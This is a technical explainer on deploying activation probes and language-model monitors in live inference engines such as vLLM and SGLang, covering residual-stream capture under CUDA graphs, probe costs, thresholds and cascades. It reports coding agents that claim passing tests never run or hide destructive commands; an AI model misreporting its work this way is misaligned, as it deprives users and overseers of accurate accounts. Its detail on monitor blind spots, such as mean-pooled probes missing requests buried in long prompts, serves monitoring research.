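# Running activation probes in live language-model services: serving cost and cascades with language-model monitors

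## How a language model is served and what a probe reads

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. It scores the text for some property, for instance that a user wants help with a cyberattack, or that the model's own answer contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Companies have begun to run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed them against cyber misuse in Gemini, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", on two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Probes are attractive because they cost less than the usual alternative, a monitor, which is a separate language model that reads the transcript and judges it. Kramár and colleagues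 note that a monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service.

One case will do to show how the pieces fit. A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that misreads dates. The assistant edits a file and reports that it fixed the function and that all tests pass. It never ran a test. Coding agents do sometimes behave like this. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, set agents' final messages against their own command logs and counted the runs that claimed passing tests without having run any, that executed a destructive command and never mentioned it, or that edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. (The count pools all three, so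 it gives no rate for the false test report alone.)

### One request through an inference engine

The programmer's request goes to an inference engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request's path through vLLM. The engine splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an identifying number, and puts the request in a waiting queue. It then repeats a cycle of picking requests to work on, running the model once over them (a forward pass), adding the new tokens to each answer, and checking whether any answer has ended.

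The first forward pass for a request is normally prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Later tokens need these vectors for attention, the operation that lets the computation for one token draw on earlier ones. The engine stores the vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and the user's wait until then is the time to first token.

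Decode follows, and produces the rest of the answer one token per pass. Each pass takes only the newest token as input and reads the cached keys and values for earlier tokens. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, whereas memory bandwidth limits decode, because the GPU must load all the model's weights and the cached keys and values to compute each new token. Decode speed is usually measured as time per output token. A coding session alternates between the two phases, as the assistant writes a command, the command runs, and its output comes back as new prompt text for another prefill.

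The KV cache is large. vLLM hands it out in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer as

2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

With 8 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, the keys and values for sixteen tokens take 65,536 bytes per layer. Over 80 layers, that is about 5 megabytes, so a session of 20,000 tokens takes about 6.5 gigabytes. Anything a probe keeps in GPU memory therefore leaves less space for the engine to serve more users.

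Engines also save work in ways that change how the data is arranged. Decode loads the whole model to produce a single token, so it is more efficient to produce tokens for many users in the same pass. Under continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch at every step. The engine lays all their tokens end to end in one long sequence and uses attention masks to stop one user's tokens from attending to another's. It may split a long prompt into chunks and spread its prefill over several passes. With prefix caching, it may also skip part of prefill when a request opens with text it has already processed.

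The largest models do not fit on one GPU. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, ran the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs. Each GPU held a slice of the weights and computed a partial result, and the GPUs then combined these results.

### Where the residual stream appears

Between the token going in and the next token coming out, the model keeps a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for it. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, starts by turning each token into a vector (the embedding) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP, a small network that treats every token separately.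 Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After layer L the stream for one token is

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where x_0 is the embedding and a and m are what the attention part and the MLP of each layer added. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

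Probes are usually attached to this sum because all the layers pass information through it. What an early layer computes about a token stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless some layer removes it. Layers read the sum by linear projection, that is, by taking weighted sums of its entries, and a linear probe does the same with its own weights.

In a running engine, the residual stream is a large table in GPU memory. During prefill it has one row for every prompt token of every request in the batch, and during decode it has one row per request. The row for the programmer's assistant is stored among rows from other users' requests. After the last layer, the engine converts the final row of each request into a score for every token in the vocabulary and samples a token. It doesn't need the rows from the middle layers again and soon reuses their memory, so a probe has to read them before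 they are overwritten.

When a model is sharded, the timing of the copy matters because each GPU may hold only a partial result halfway through a layer. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution was added, when the eight GPUs had already merged their partial results. Copying earlier would have meant reassembling fragments from every GPU. After the merge, the GPUs held the same values, so copying from all of them would have produced duplicates.

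### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one activation:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is one more learned number. The dot product w·x is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and the sigmoid maps w·x + b to a number between 0 and 1. For a residual stream 8,192 entries wide, the probe has 8,193 learned numbers.

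Whoever builds a probe still has to choose which layer and which tokens it reads. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes training a separate probe at every layer on the last token of the response, on the grounds that the model has by then committed to an honest or deceptive answer. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages w·x over all of a text's tokens before applying the sigmoid. Averaging can dilute the signal when only a short part of a long text matters, such as one false sentence at the end of a long coding session.

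Training needs transcripts with labels: y = 1 where the property is present and y = 0 where it is absent. The developer runs each transcript through the model and saves the activations. Since the text already exists, this takes prefill alone. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the cross-entropy loss small, which for one transcript with score s is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

The loss is near zero when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score moves further toward the wrong label. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights. Because w fits the activations of one model, OpenAI trains and tunes its classifiers separately for each model.

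Getting good labels is the harder part, at least for honesty. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. For much of the set, they took existing conversations with a known truthful or deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply, so they knew each label from how they had built the example. A small part covers special cases, including one close to the unrun test, in which assistants misrepresent their earlier tool calls. Most of the set is artificial, which Hollinsworth and colleagues list as a limitation.

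### Cheap arithmetic, costly access

A language-model monitor that checks the programmer's session tokenises the transcript together with its own instructions, runs a prefill through all of its own weights, fills its own KV cache, and usually decodes a verdict. The probe reuses activations that the assistant's model has already computed. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations for each token. A linear probe on an activation with 8,192 entries needs about 16,000. McKenzie and colleagues put the computational saving from their probes at six orders of magnitude compared with language-model monitors.

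That comparison assumes, as McKenzie and colleagues state, that the model is already answering users, so producing its activations takes no additional computation. This is fair for the arithmetic, but it leaves out the work of extracting the activations. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, point out that vLLM and SGLang offer only limited ways to extract internal data, and that the hooks in PyTorch, the framework underneath most of these models, serve mainly for offline debugging. A hook that calls Python code in the middle of a forward pass can push the engine onto a slower path, and it is hard to combine with CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays without new instructions from the CPU. The general-purpose tool that Yu and colleagues wrote to avoid these problems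 has 11,000 lines of code. The operator also has to trace every row of a mixed batch back to the right request and token, because assigning a score to the wrong user would be worse than having no score.

Some probes also require the model to process a little extra text. To check an agent's actions, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question after each tool call, fill in "Yes." and "No." as alternative replies, and use the difference between the probe's two scores. Processing the added tokens is quick if the KV cache still holds the session, but it is work that serving the user alone would not require.

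### Thresholds, errors and the cascade

The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores above it. In an invented example, a service produces 10,000 final messages in a day, and 100 of them report tests nobody ran. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags 90 of the 100 false reports and 495 of the other 9,900 messages. Its false negative rate, the share of target cases it misses, is 10%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the false positives to 99, or 1%, but increase the missed false reports from 10 to 40. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so lowering both requires a better probe.

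With a false positive rate of 5%, only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Honest messages so outnumber false ones that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces 495 false alarms. The flags are therefore too unreliable to justify accusing users' assistants.

In a cascade, the probe scores all 10,000 messages and passes the 585 it flags to a monitor, an escalation rate of 5.85%. If the monitor confirms 85 of the 90 false reports and wrongly confirms 15 of the 495 honest ones, the whole system has a false positive rate of about 0.15% and a false negative rate of 15%, and the monitor has read 585 transcripts rather than 10,000. Because the monitor sees only what the probe flags, it can't catch the 10 false reports the probe missed, so even a perfect monitor couldn't bring the system's false negative rate below the probe's 10%.

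For that reason, the operator will usually set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at this stage, where they use computing time but do not yet affect a user. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged both too weak to act alone where errors directly affect users, and saw more promise in using probes as a filter with a looser threshold. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that the probe decides the clear cases at both ends and a language model gets only the uncertain cases in between.

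The unrun test is a convenient example partly because the truth is easy to check. Parikh found such cases without a probe or a monitor, using only counts and fixed lists of strings to compare with the command log. When a log exists and the falsehood has a predictable form, a rule like this is probably the better first check. Probes are more useful when nobody can write the rule in advance.

### Who can run a probe

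Normally, only the operator of a model's weights can run a probe on it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes a model's owner, who can examine its internals, from a business that deploys somebody else's model and has the prompts, logs and records of tool calls but not the weights. A company that rents its coding assistant through a closed API is such a business. It can compare the assistant's final message with the command log, or pay for a monitor to do so. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) presents a detector of invented facts that relies on internal states, and therefore rules out using it directly with closed APIs that return only text or token probabilities.

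Providers have a reason to withhold activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, and may even allow some of its weights to be recovered. It adds that an API can reduce the risk if the parameters stay on the developer's servers. A provider could go further by running the probe itself and returning only the score, but the customer would then have to trust a probe it cannot inspect.

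The remaining workaround is to feed the transcript to an open-weight model and probe that model instead. This brings back most of the expense of a monitor, because the second model has to process the whole transcript. The probe also reads the second model's activations rather than those of the model being monitored. That may not matter much for the unrun test, since the transcript contains the evidence, but it matters a great deal for what Hollinsworth and colleagues call introspective falsehoods, in which the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another.

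## Reading activations inside a running inference engine

An operator who holds the model's weights still has to copy the activation before the engine reuses its memory. In research code this takes a few lines. PyTorch lets a developer attach a hook to any part of a model, such as a layer. The hook is a Python function that PyTorch calls with the layer's output each time the layer finishes, and it can save, score or change that output. In a production engine the same lines usually either do nothing or slow down every user's answers, because of how the engine sends work to the GPU.

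### What a CUDA graph saves

A forward pass consists of hundreds of separate GPU operations, called kernels, such as matrix multiplications, normalisations and attention. In ordinary "eager" execution, Python code on the CPU steps through the model and launches the kernels one at a time. Each launch takes CPU time, however small the kernel. Kernels are very small during decode, and *Foundry* (2026) notes that launching them individually can take up a significant fraction of the total latency.

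A CUDA graph removes most of this overhead. At startup, the engine runs an ordinary forward pass in a recording mode, and the CUDA software logs every kernel launch and memory copy and the dependencies between them. After that, the engine replays the whole recording with a single launch.

In eager execution the CPU can issue kernels while the GPU is still working on earlier ones, so roughly

time per pass ≈ max(number of kernels × CPU time per launch, GPU time).

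Losing CUDA graphs slows inference most at small batches. Suppose a model has 320 kernels, the CPU takes 50 microseconds to launch each one, and the GPU needs 6 milliseconds to do the work for one user. Launching takes 16 milliseconds, so the GPU sits idle for 10 of them, and a graph would cut the pass to about 6. Once the batch has enough users that the GPU needs 16 milliseconds anyway, the CPU keeps up and the graph saves almost no time. The penalty can last well beyond a batch of one, because decode time is mostly spent loading the model's weights and therefore grows slowly as users join.

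Launch overhead matters less during prefill because each kernel has more work to do. Goodfire left CUDA graphs out of its tool for this reason, since it only needed activations from prefill. The case for leaving them out is weaker in a live service. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* reports prefill times for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on four recent GPUs, handling one request at a time. Prefill ran 1.93 times as fast with a graph of the whole pass as with eager execution. The speedup was the same across a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that the bottleneck was launching kernels rather than arithmetic. Goodfire probably lost much less speed by omitting graphs, because it packed many documents into each batch.

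### Why a hook stops working

Replaying a graph does not run any Python, so a hook's function may run while the engine records the graph but won't run again when the engine replays it for users. Any GPU operations the function launches during recording become part of the graph and repeat with each replay. Its Python work, such as adding a tensor to a list or deciding which user's row to keep, happens only during recording.

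The crude solution is to switch off CUDA graphs for the whole engine, which forces eager execution. *ProbeX*, one developer's open-source repository for running linear probes on live vLLM and SGLang servers, reports measurements of the slowdown. With one request at a time, time per output token rose by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. The slowdown also affects users whose requests the probe never reads.

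One compromise is to interrupt the graph where the hook has to run. Engines already do this for attention during prefill. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), vLLM and SGLang record decode as one full graph but split prefill into pieces and run attention eagerly between them, because the shape of the attention computation changes with prompt length. SGLang now lets developers mark any function to run as ordinary Python between two recorded segments, and a probe could run the same way.

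In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) tested a split of this kind in EasySteer, a tool that modifies activations inside vLLM. The split raised mean time to first token by up to 59% and mean time between tokens by up to 68%. These maximums come from tests that included interventions at every layer, and a probe at one layer would need only one interruption. Still, it would be odd to accept such a slowdown from a monitor whose main attraction is low overhead.

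### Recording the copy inside the graph

The better remedy is to turn the reading itself into a GPU operation and record it with the rest of the pass. The operation has to obey the rules of replay. As *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) puts them, the operations, the shapes of the tensors and their memory addresses must stay fixed from one replay to the next, and only the values stored in the tensors may change. An in-graph tap, as ProbeX calls its version, works like this:

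1. At startup, the engine sets aside a buffer in GPU memory at an address that will never change. It needs a row for every token in the largest batch. With a residual stream 8,192 entries wide and two bytes per entry, 256 requests in decode need 4 MiB, and a prefill chunk of 8,192 tokens needs 128 MiB.
2. The developer writes the copy as a custom operation, which PyTorch treats as a single unit, and inserts it into the code of the chosen layer. The operation in *ProbeX* does only GPU work of fixed shape and never calls back to the CPU.
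3. The engine records its graphs as usual, and the copy becomes one more entry in each. There are several graphs because each one fits only one batch size. The engine pads a smaller batch to the next size up, so that, in an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch of 31 tokens runs in a graph made for 32 with one dummy token added.
4. On every replay, the GPU computes the layer, copies the residual stream into the buffer and carries on with the next layer.
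5. The probe reads the buffer before the next pass overwrites it. Its dot product can be another recorded operation, in which case the activation never leaves the GPU. Only the score has to, and that is a few bytes per request. In OrigaMI, scores travel to the CPU at the end of each pass, when the engine has to synchronise with the CPU for scheduling anyway.

Under the fixed-address rule, an operator can overwrite the probe's weights in place on a running server, since only the values change. Adding a tap at another layer normally means recording the graphs again. Blum and colleagues timed a restart of vLLM at 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, with about 70% of the time spent on recording. During a restart, the server can't answer requests, and those in progress lose their KV caches.

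OrigaMI avoids restarts by recording every probe the operator might want, then switching individual entries in the graph on or off between passes, which takes microseconds. A probe that is off adds no measurable delay. To support different probe choices for different users, the engine updates a small table before each pass, with one bit for each request-probe pair. The table stays at a fixed address, and each probe's kernel reads its own bits to select which rows to process.

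### What the tap costs

*ProbeX* reports about 0% overhead for its tap on both engines. The tests ran on A100 and H100 GPUs with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same pattern on all three models. Absolute latencies varied with the host machine, but the ratios were reproducible. These results would be weak evidence by themselves, because they come from one developer's repository and the headline figure is for a single request at a time.

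Blum and colleagues separately tested their own implementation in vLLM. On Llama-3.1-8B, probing or steering (modifying the activation) at one layer or at all layers changed four measures of latency and throughput by between 0.5% and 5.6%. They kept the server saturated with requests, so their result covers the large batches that ProbeX's headline figure does not. Across nine applications and up to four models, throughput fell by 1.84% on average, and a probe reading a single layer caused one of the smallest losses. With six applications active at once, throughput was 9.7% below that of plain vLLM. Differences of a fraction of a percent mean little in such tests. For example, Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some applications than with none, which they traced to a change in memory layout.

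In *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an instrument permanently at one layer in SGLang under CUDA graphs, and its overhead stayed within the server's normal variation. The instrument checks stored attention data for corruption and doesn't read the residual stream, so the result gives some support to the recording method but not to probes.

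Blum and colleagues also tested nnsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that run models eagerly. On a saturated server, where the formula above implies a modest penalty, these tools increased the mean time between tokens by 154% to 494%. This is probably because they run a lot of their own Python code in every pass, which further delays the launches. The measured increases would then include this overhead as well as the effect of losing CUDA graphs.

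In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports a small benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B in which using a hook to capture one layer added no resolvable latency at a batch size of one and 0.067% at a batch size of eight. The captured tensor took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text, and a forward pass at a batch size of one took about 26 milliseconds. Gao measured only the overhead added by the capture on a stack where the hook already works, whereas ProbeX's 194% is the overhead of switching a fast server to a mode in which a hook can work. Together, the results suggest that copying one layer adds almost no overhead and that the large slowdown comes from the eager execution an ordinary hook requires. Gao's measurement excludes the probe's own computation, which has to be added in either case.

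### Reading the right vector

Recording a tap in the right place takes some care, because an optimised engine may never store the residual stream as a single tensor at the end of a layer. In the notation of the previous section, the stream after layer L is

x_L = x_(L−1) + a_L + m_L.

vLLM and SGLang postpone the last addition. They combine it with the normalisation at the start of the next layer in one fused kernel, which saves a trip to GPU memory. In a model such as Llama, the layer therefore returns two tensors. One holds m_L, the MLP's contribution. The other, which the code calls the residual, holds x_(L−1) + a_L. Only their sum is the vector that the probe needs.

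If someone saves only the first tensor, its shape is still correct, so the probe produces scores without an error message. *VERS* (2026), which steers a model inside vLLM, describes editing the sum for this reason. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through a few of many parallel MLPs, it makes the edit after the engine combines the experts' outputs.

Layer numbers cause a similar problem. Researchers often train probes on activations from Hugging Face Transformers, a library for running models outside a production engine. Its list of hidden states begins with the embedding, so the sum at the engine's layer L matches entry L+1 in that list, as *ProbeX* notes. A probe reading one layer too early could be hard to notice, because neighbouring layers share most of the terms in the sum and the scores might get only slightly worse.

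A sensible check is to run the same text through both systems and compare the activations. Those from ProbeX's tap had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with those from Hugging Face, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Small differences from rounding are normal. With both engines, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.994 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

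Wei and colleagues list three other easily missed faults from their own work: one instrument overwrote one layer's data with another's, another read past the valid end of a tensor into uninitialised memory, and a third was attached to code that the model never ran. Each time, the program finished normally and printed a plausible but wrong number. Before looking at the results, they now check that the instrument covered every layer it should have, and then that the values are of a reasonable size. Because they insert their code by matching exact passages of the engine's source, they also check that the number of matches is what they expected. That check would be useful to anyone patching an engine that changes from month to month.

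### Matching rows to requests

Once the buffer holds the right vectors, the software has to work out whose they are. Suppose one pass contains a new token for another user, a 512-token chunk of the programmer's coding session, and a new token for a third user. The rows in the buffer are then:

| Rows | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | another user's newest token |
| 1–512 | one chunk of the programmer's session |
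| 513 | a third user's newest token |
| 514 onwards | padding up to the size of the recorded graph |

The layout may change in the next pass as some requests finish and others join. The engine keeps a list of row boundaries, here 0, 1, 513 and 514, and a list of request IDs. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plugin that reads and modifies activations in vLLM, uses both lists to extract each request's rows. It also discards surplus rows at the end of an answer, because vLLM's scheduler sometimes runs ahead and computes tokens that the user never receives.

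A session of 20,000 tokens might arrive in forty chunks, so a probe that averages over the whole text must keep some state between passes. A linear probe doesn't need to store the activations. For each request it can keep a running sum S of w·x and a token count n, update both with each chunk, and compute sigmoid(S/n + b) whenever it needs a score. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt has to know which chunk is the final one. Goodfire recovered each token's absolute position by adding its position within the chunk to the chunk's starting position. In SGLang, some metadata fields were easy to misread because they mean different things in prefill and in decode, including the field for sequence lengths.

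Goodfire could do this sorting on the CPU afterwards because it was collecting data for research. A live probe meant to stop an answer partway has to do it on every pass, within the graph's constraints. The CPU usually writes the current boundaries or request numbers into a fixed buffer before each replay, as OrigaMI does with its table of bits.

Splitting the model over several GPUs (tensor parallelism) adds little to this work if the activations are read where Goodfire placed its copy, after the GPUs have merged their partial results. vLLM-lens then captures the stream on only one GPU, but it applies steering on every GPU because their copies of the stream would otherwise diverge. If a model is too large for one machine, the operator may also place successive layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). Only the GPUs that run the probe's layer can then supply its activation.

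### What the current tools support

Operators do not have to write all of this from scratch, but the available tools differ in ways that matter for live use, and some have changed substantially during 2026.

vLLM-lens reads the residual stream at any chosen layers and supports models split over many GPUs and machines. Different requests in the same batch can have different treatment. It relies on PyTorch hooks, though, and according to *ProbeX* it forces the whole engine into eager mode. Version 1.1.0 also returns its activations along with the finished response. That suits audits and the collection of training data better than a probe that has to intervene during an answer.

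IBM's vLLM Hook has advanced the most. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 4 November 2026) describes a version that keeps CUDA graphs on by default and captures each layer's activations in a fixed buffer. PyTorch hooks remain an option in eager mode. Comparisons from the spring that rule the tool out for production because of its hooks are therefore out of date. The tool works with vLLM's standard server and includes several example probes. One reads the last token of an agent's prompt and estimates the risk that the next tool call will follow an instruction planted by an attacker. Ko and colleagues call the remaining slowdown in decode small but give no figure. They also advise developers to capture as little as possible. IBM's *vLLM.hook* page reports that, in the earlier version, latency was much lower when the tool captured only the last token, and did not grow with prompt length.

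nnsight gives researchers access to almost any intermediate value and lets them write arbitrary interventions. In the tests by Blum and colleagues it was far too slow for a production service. Its developers have been working on a faster version for vLLM, so those figures may not describe its current state.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents the software that runs Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models. The software is built on vLLM and offers 34 standard places to read or write activations, with the same names for every supported architecture. Lin reports that it has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on one large model, and that its outputs were checked on over 50 models. Transformers is slow to begin with, so an operator would want a comparison with plain vLLM. The fastest mode uses additional GPU memory, which would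 leave less room for the KV cache.

| Tool | Method of capture | Evidence on speed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vLLM-lens* 1.1.0 | PyTorch hooks, residual stream only | forces eager mode, by *ProbeX*'s account | audits and training data on very large models |
| vLLM Hook v1 | fixed buffers inside CUDA graphs | "small" overhead, by Ko and colleagues' account | probes on a standard vLLM server |
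| nnsight | Python code run between operations | at least 154% more time between tokens, as Blum and colleagues measured it | flexible research |
| interp-engine v1 | 34 standard locations in vLLM | over 40 times Hugging Face Transformers, according to Lin | research and public demonstrations across many models |
| OrigaMI | kernels inside CUDA graphs, switchable per request | 0.5–5.6% overhead | several probes on one server |
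| *ProbeX* | one copy inside CUDA graphs | about 0% overhead | a single linear probe on vLLM or SGLang |

The two tools with the best measurements are also the least mature. OrigaMI is a research prototype, and a developer has to choose the insertion points by hand for each new model architecture. Blum and colleagues say that a production system would also need to isolate each application's memory from the others and check that custom kernels are safe to record, and that OrigaMI does neither. ProbeX is small enough to read in full, which helps an operator who intends to maintain a private version.

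An operator who only needs a probe's score can keep the activation on the GPU. The general-purpose tool by Yu and colleagues and vLLM's optional hidden-state extraction are instead for saving whole activations, for instance to train a new probe.

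## What it costs to turn activations into a score

After the tap copies the residual stream into a buffer, the probe multiplies these activations by its weights and combines the results for all the tokens into one number. Both steps take little compute, and an operator can nearly ignore the multiplication. The method used to combine the tokens largely determines whether the probe works on long texts.

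### Counting operations

For an activation of width d, a linear probe's dot product takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d operations per token. Some probes read several layers at once. They join the activations of L layers end to end and give every entry its own weight, which takes

2 × L × d

operations per token. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a separate language model with N parameters needs about 2N.

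*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It compares the computation needed for a probe and for a separate classifier, using two of Google's open-weight models. The paper lists Gemma 3 27B as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe on all its layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B as the classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

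Those dimensions are probably too small for Gemma 3 27B, but larger ones would hardly change the conclusion. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B has 81 activations per token (the embedding and the output of 80 layers), each 8,192 entries wide. A probe on all of them needs 1.33 million operations per token, and the 4-billion-parameter classifier still needs 6,000 times as many. The 2N rule leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the computation a separate classifier needs on long transcripts.

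### From operations to milliseconds

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a probe on six models. The probe predicts whether an agent needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to complete a task. It reads every layer at the last token of the prompt and produces one score per prompt. The times below cover extracting the activations and computing the score. The operation counts are calculated from the formula above.

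| Model | Activation entries read | Operations | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59,392 | 0.12 million | 0.38 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 94,720 | 0.19 million | 0.38 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 135,168 | 0.27 million | 0.35 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 209,920 | 0.42 million | 0.40 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 332,800 | 0.67 million | 0.57 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 663,552 | 1.33 million | 0.69 ms |

The largest probe does eleven times as much arithmetic as the smallest but takes less than twice as long. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second would finish 1.33 million in about 13 nanoseconds, so nearly all of the 0.69 milliseconds must go to fixed work, such as launching kernels and collecting activations from 81 places.

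A fixed delay of 0.69 milliseconds matters little if it occurs once per prompt, since Sun and colleagues put a typical prefill at 10 to 100 milliseconds. They put each generated token at 5 to 50 milliseconds, so running the probe separately after every token would add between 1.4% and 14% to the time per output token. That overhead is a good reason to run a probe that scores an answer during generation inside the CUDA graph, where it needs no separate kernel launches.

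### Keeping a running score

A session of 20,000 tokens produces 20,000 token scores. The running mean described earlier reduces them to a single score by storing two numbers, and the main alternatives need little more storage.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed an exponential moving average:

E_t = α z_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0.

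Here z_t is the score of token t, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They and Kramár and colleagues both set α to 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the latest five together about 97%. A text's score is the highest value E reaches. A service that acts as soon as E crosses a threshold has to store only E between tokens. A plain average over the latest 16 tokens would require storing 16 scores, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the moving average for live use.

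An attention probe learns which tokens should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small two-layer network, 100 units wide, first turns each activation into a shorter vector y_t. The probe has several heads, usually ten, and each head has two learned vectors, q and v. The product r_t = q·y_t sets how much the token counts, and u_t = v·y_t is what it contributes. After n tokens, the output of one head is the weighted average

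A_n = (e^(r_1) u_1 + … + e^(r_n) u_n) / Z_n, with Z_n = e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_n),

and the probe's score is the sum over the heads.

Every new token changes Z, and with it the weight of every earlier token, so it might seem that the probe has to start the sum again each time. It doesn't. When token n+1 arrives, the probe computes

Z_(n+1) = Z_n + e^(r_(n+1))

β_(n+1) = e^(r_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1)

A_(n+1) = A_n + β_(n+1) (u_(n+1) − A_n).

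This is again a moving average, except that the step β depends on the token. Since Z is a sum of exponentials, it can grow too large for the computer to represent. The probe therefore stores its logarithm, ℓ_n = log Z_n, and updates that instead:

m = max(ℓ_n, r_(n+1))

ℓ_(n+1) = m + log(e^(ℓ_n − m) + e^(r_(n+1) − m))

β_(n+1) = e^(r_(n+1) − ℓ_(n+1)).

Each head needs two stored numbers, A and ℓ, so ten heads need twenty, however long the text is. This works because the query q is the same for every token. In the language model's own attention, each token has a new query, so the engine has to keep a KV cache.

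Most of an attention probe's arithmetic is in its small network. A layer with 100 units computes 100 dot products with the activation. If the activation has 8,192 dimensions, this takes about 1.6 million operations per token, as many as a linear probe that reads 100 of the language model's layers.

The maximum of rolling means restricts the weighted average to the latest ten tokens:

R_t = (e^(r_(t−9)) u_(t−9) + … + e^(r_t) u_t) / (e^(r_(t−9)) + … + e^(r_t)).

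The final score is the highest R_t in the text. The probe has to store the highest R_t so far and the last ten pairs of r and u for each head, which come to about 200 numbers for ten heads.

### Why the method matters in long texts

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on prompts close to a million tokens long. They made the attack prompts by placing a harmful request about hacking before, after or among whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts similarly from ordinary coding requests. The probes in this table were trained only on short prompts.

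| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe over the whole text | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax probe, highest single token for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% |

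The mean fails because even very high scores on a short request barely change the average over a long prompt. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt.

Attention may not solve this in long texts because its weights must add up to one. If one token has r = 7 and every other token has r = 0, that token gets 52% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.1% in a text of 900,000. It would need an r of about 13.7 to get half the weight in the longer text. A probe trained on short prompts has little opportunity to learn values that high. Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.34%, but took far more resources.

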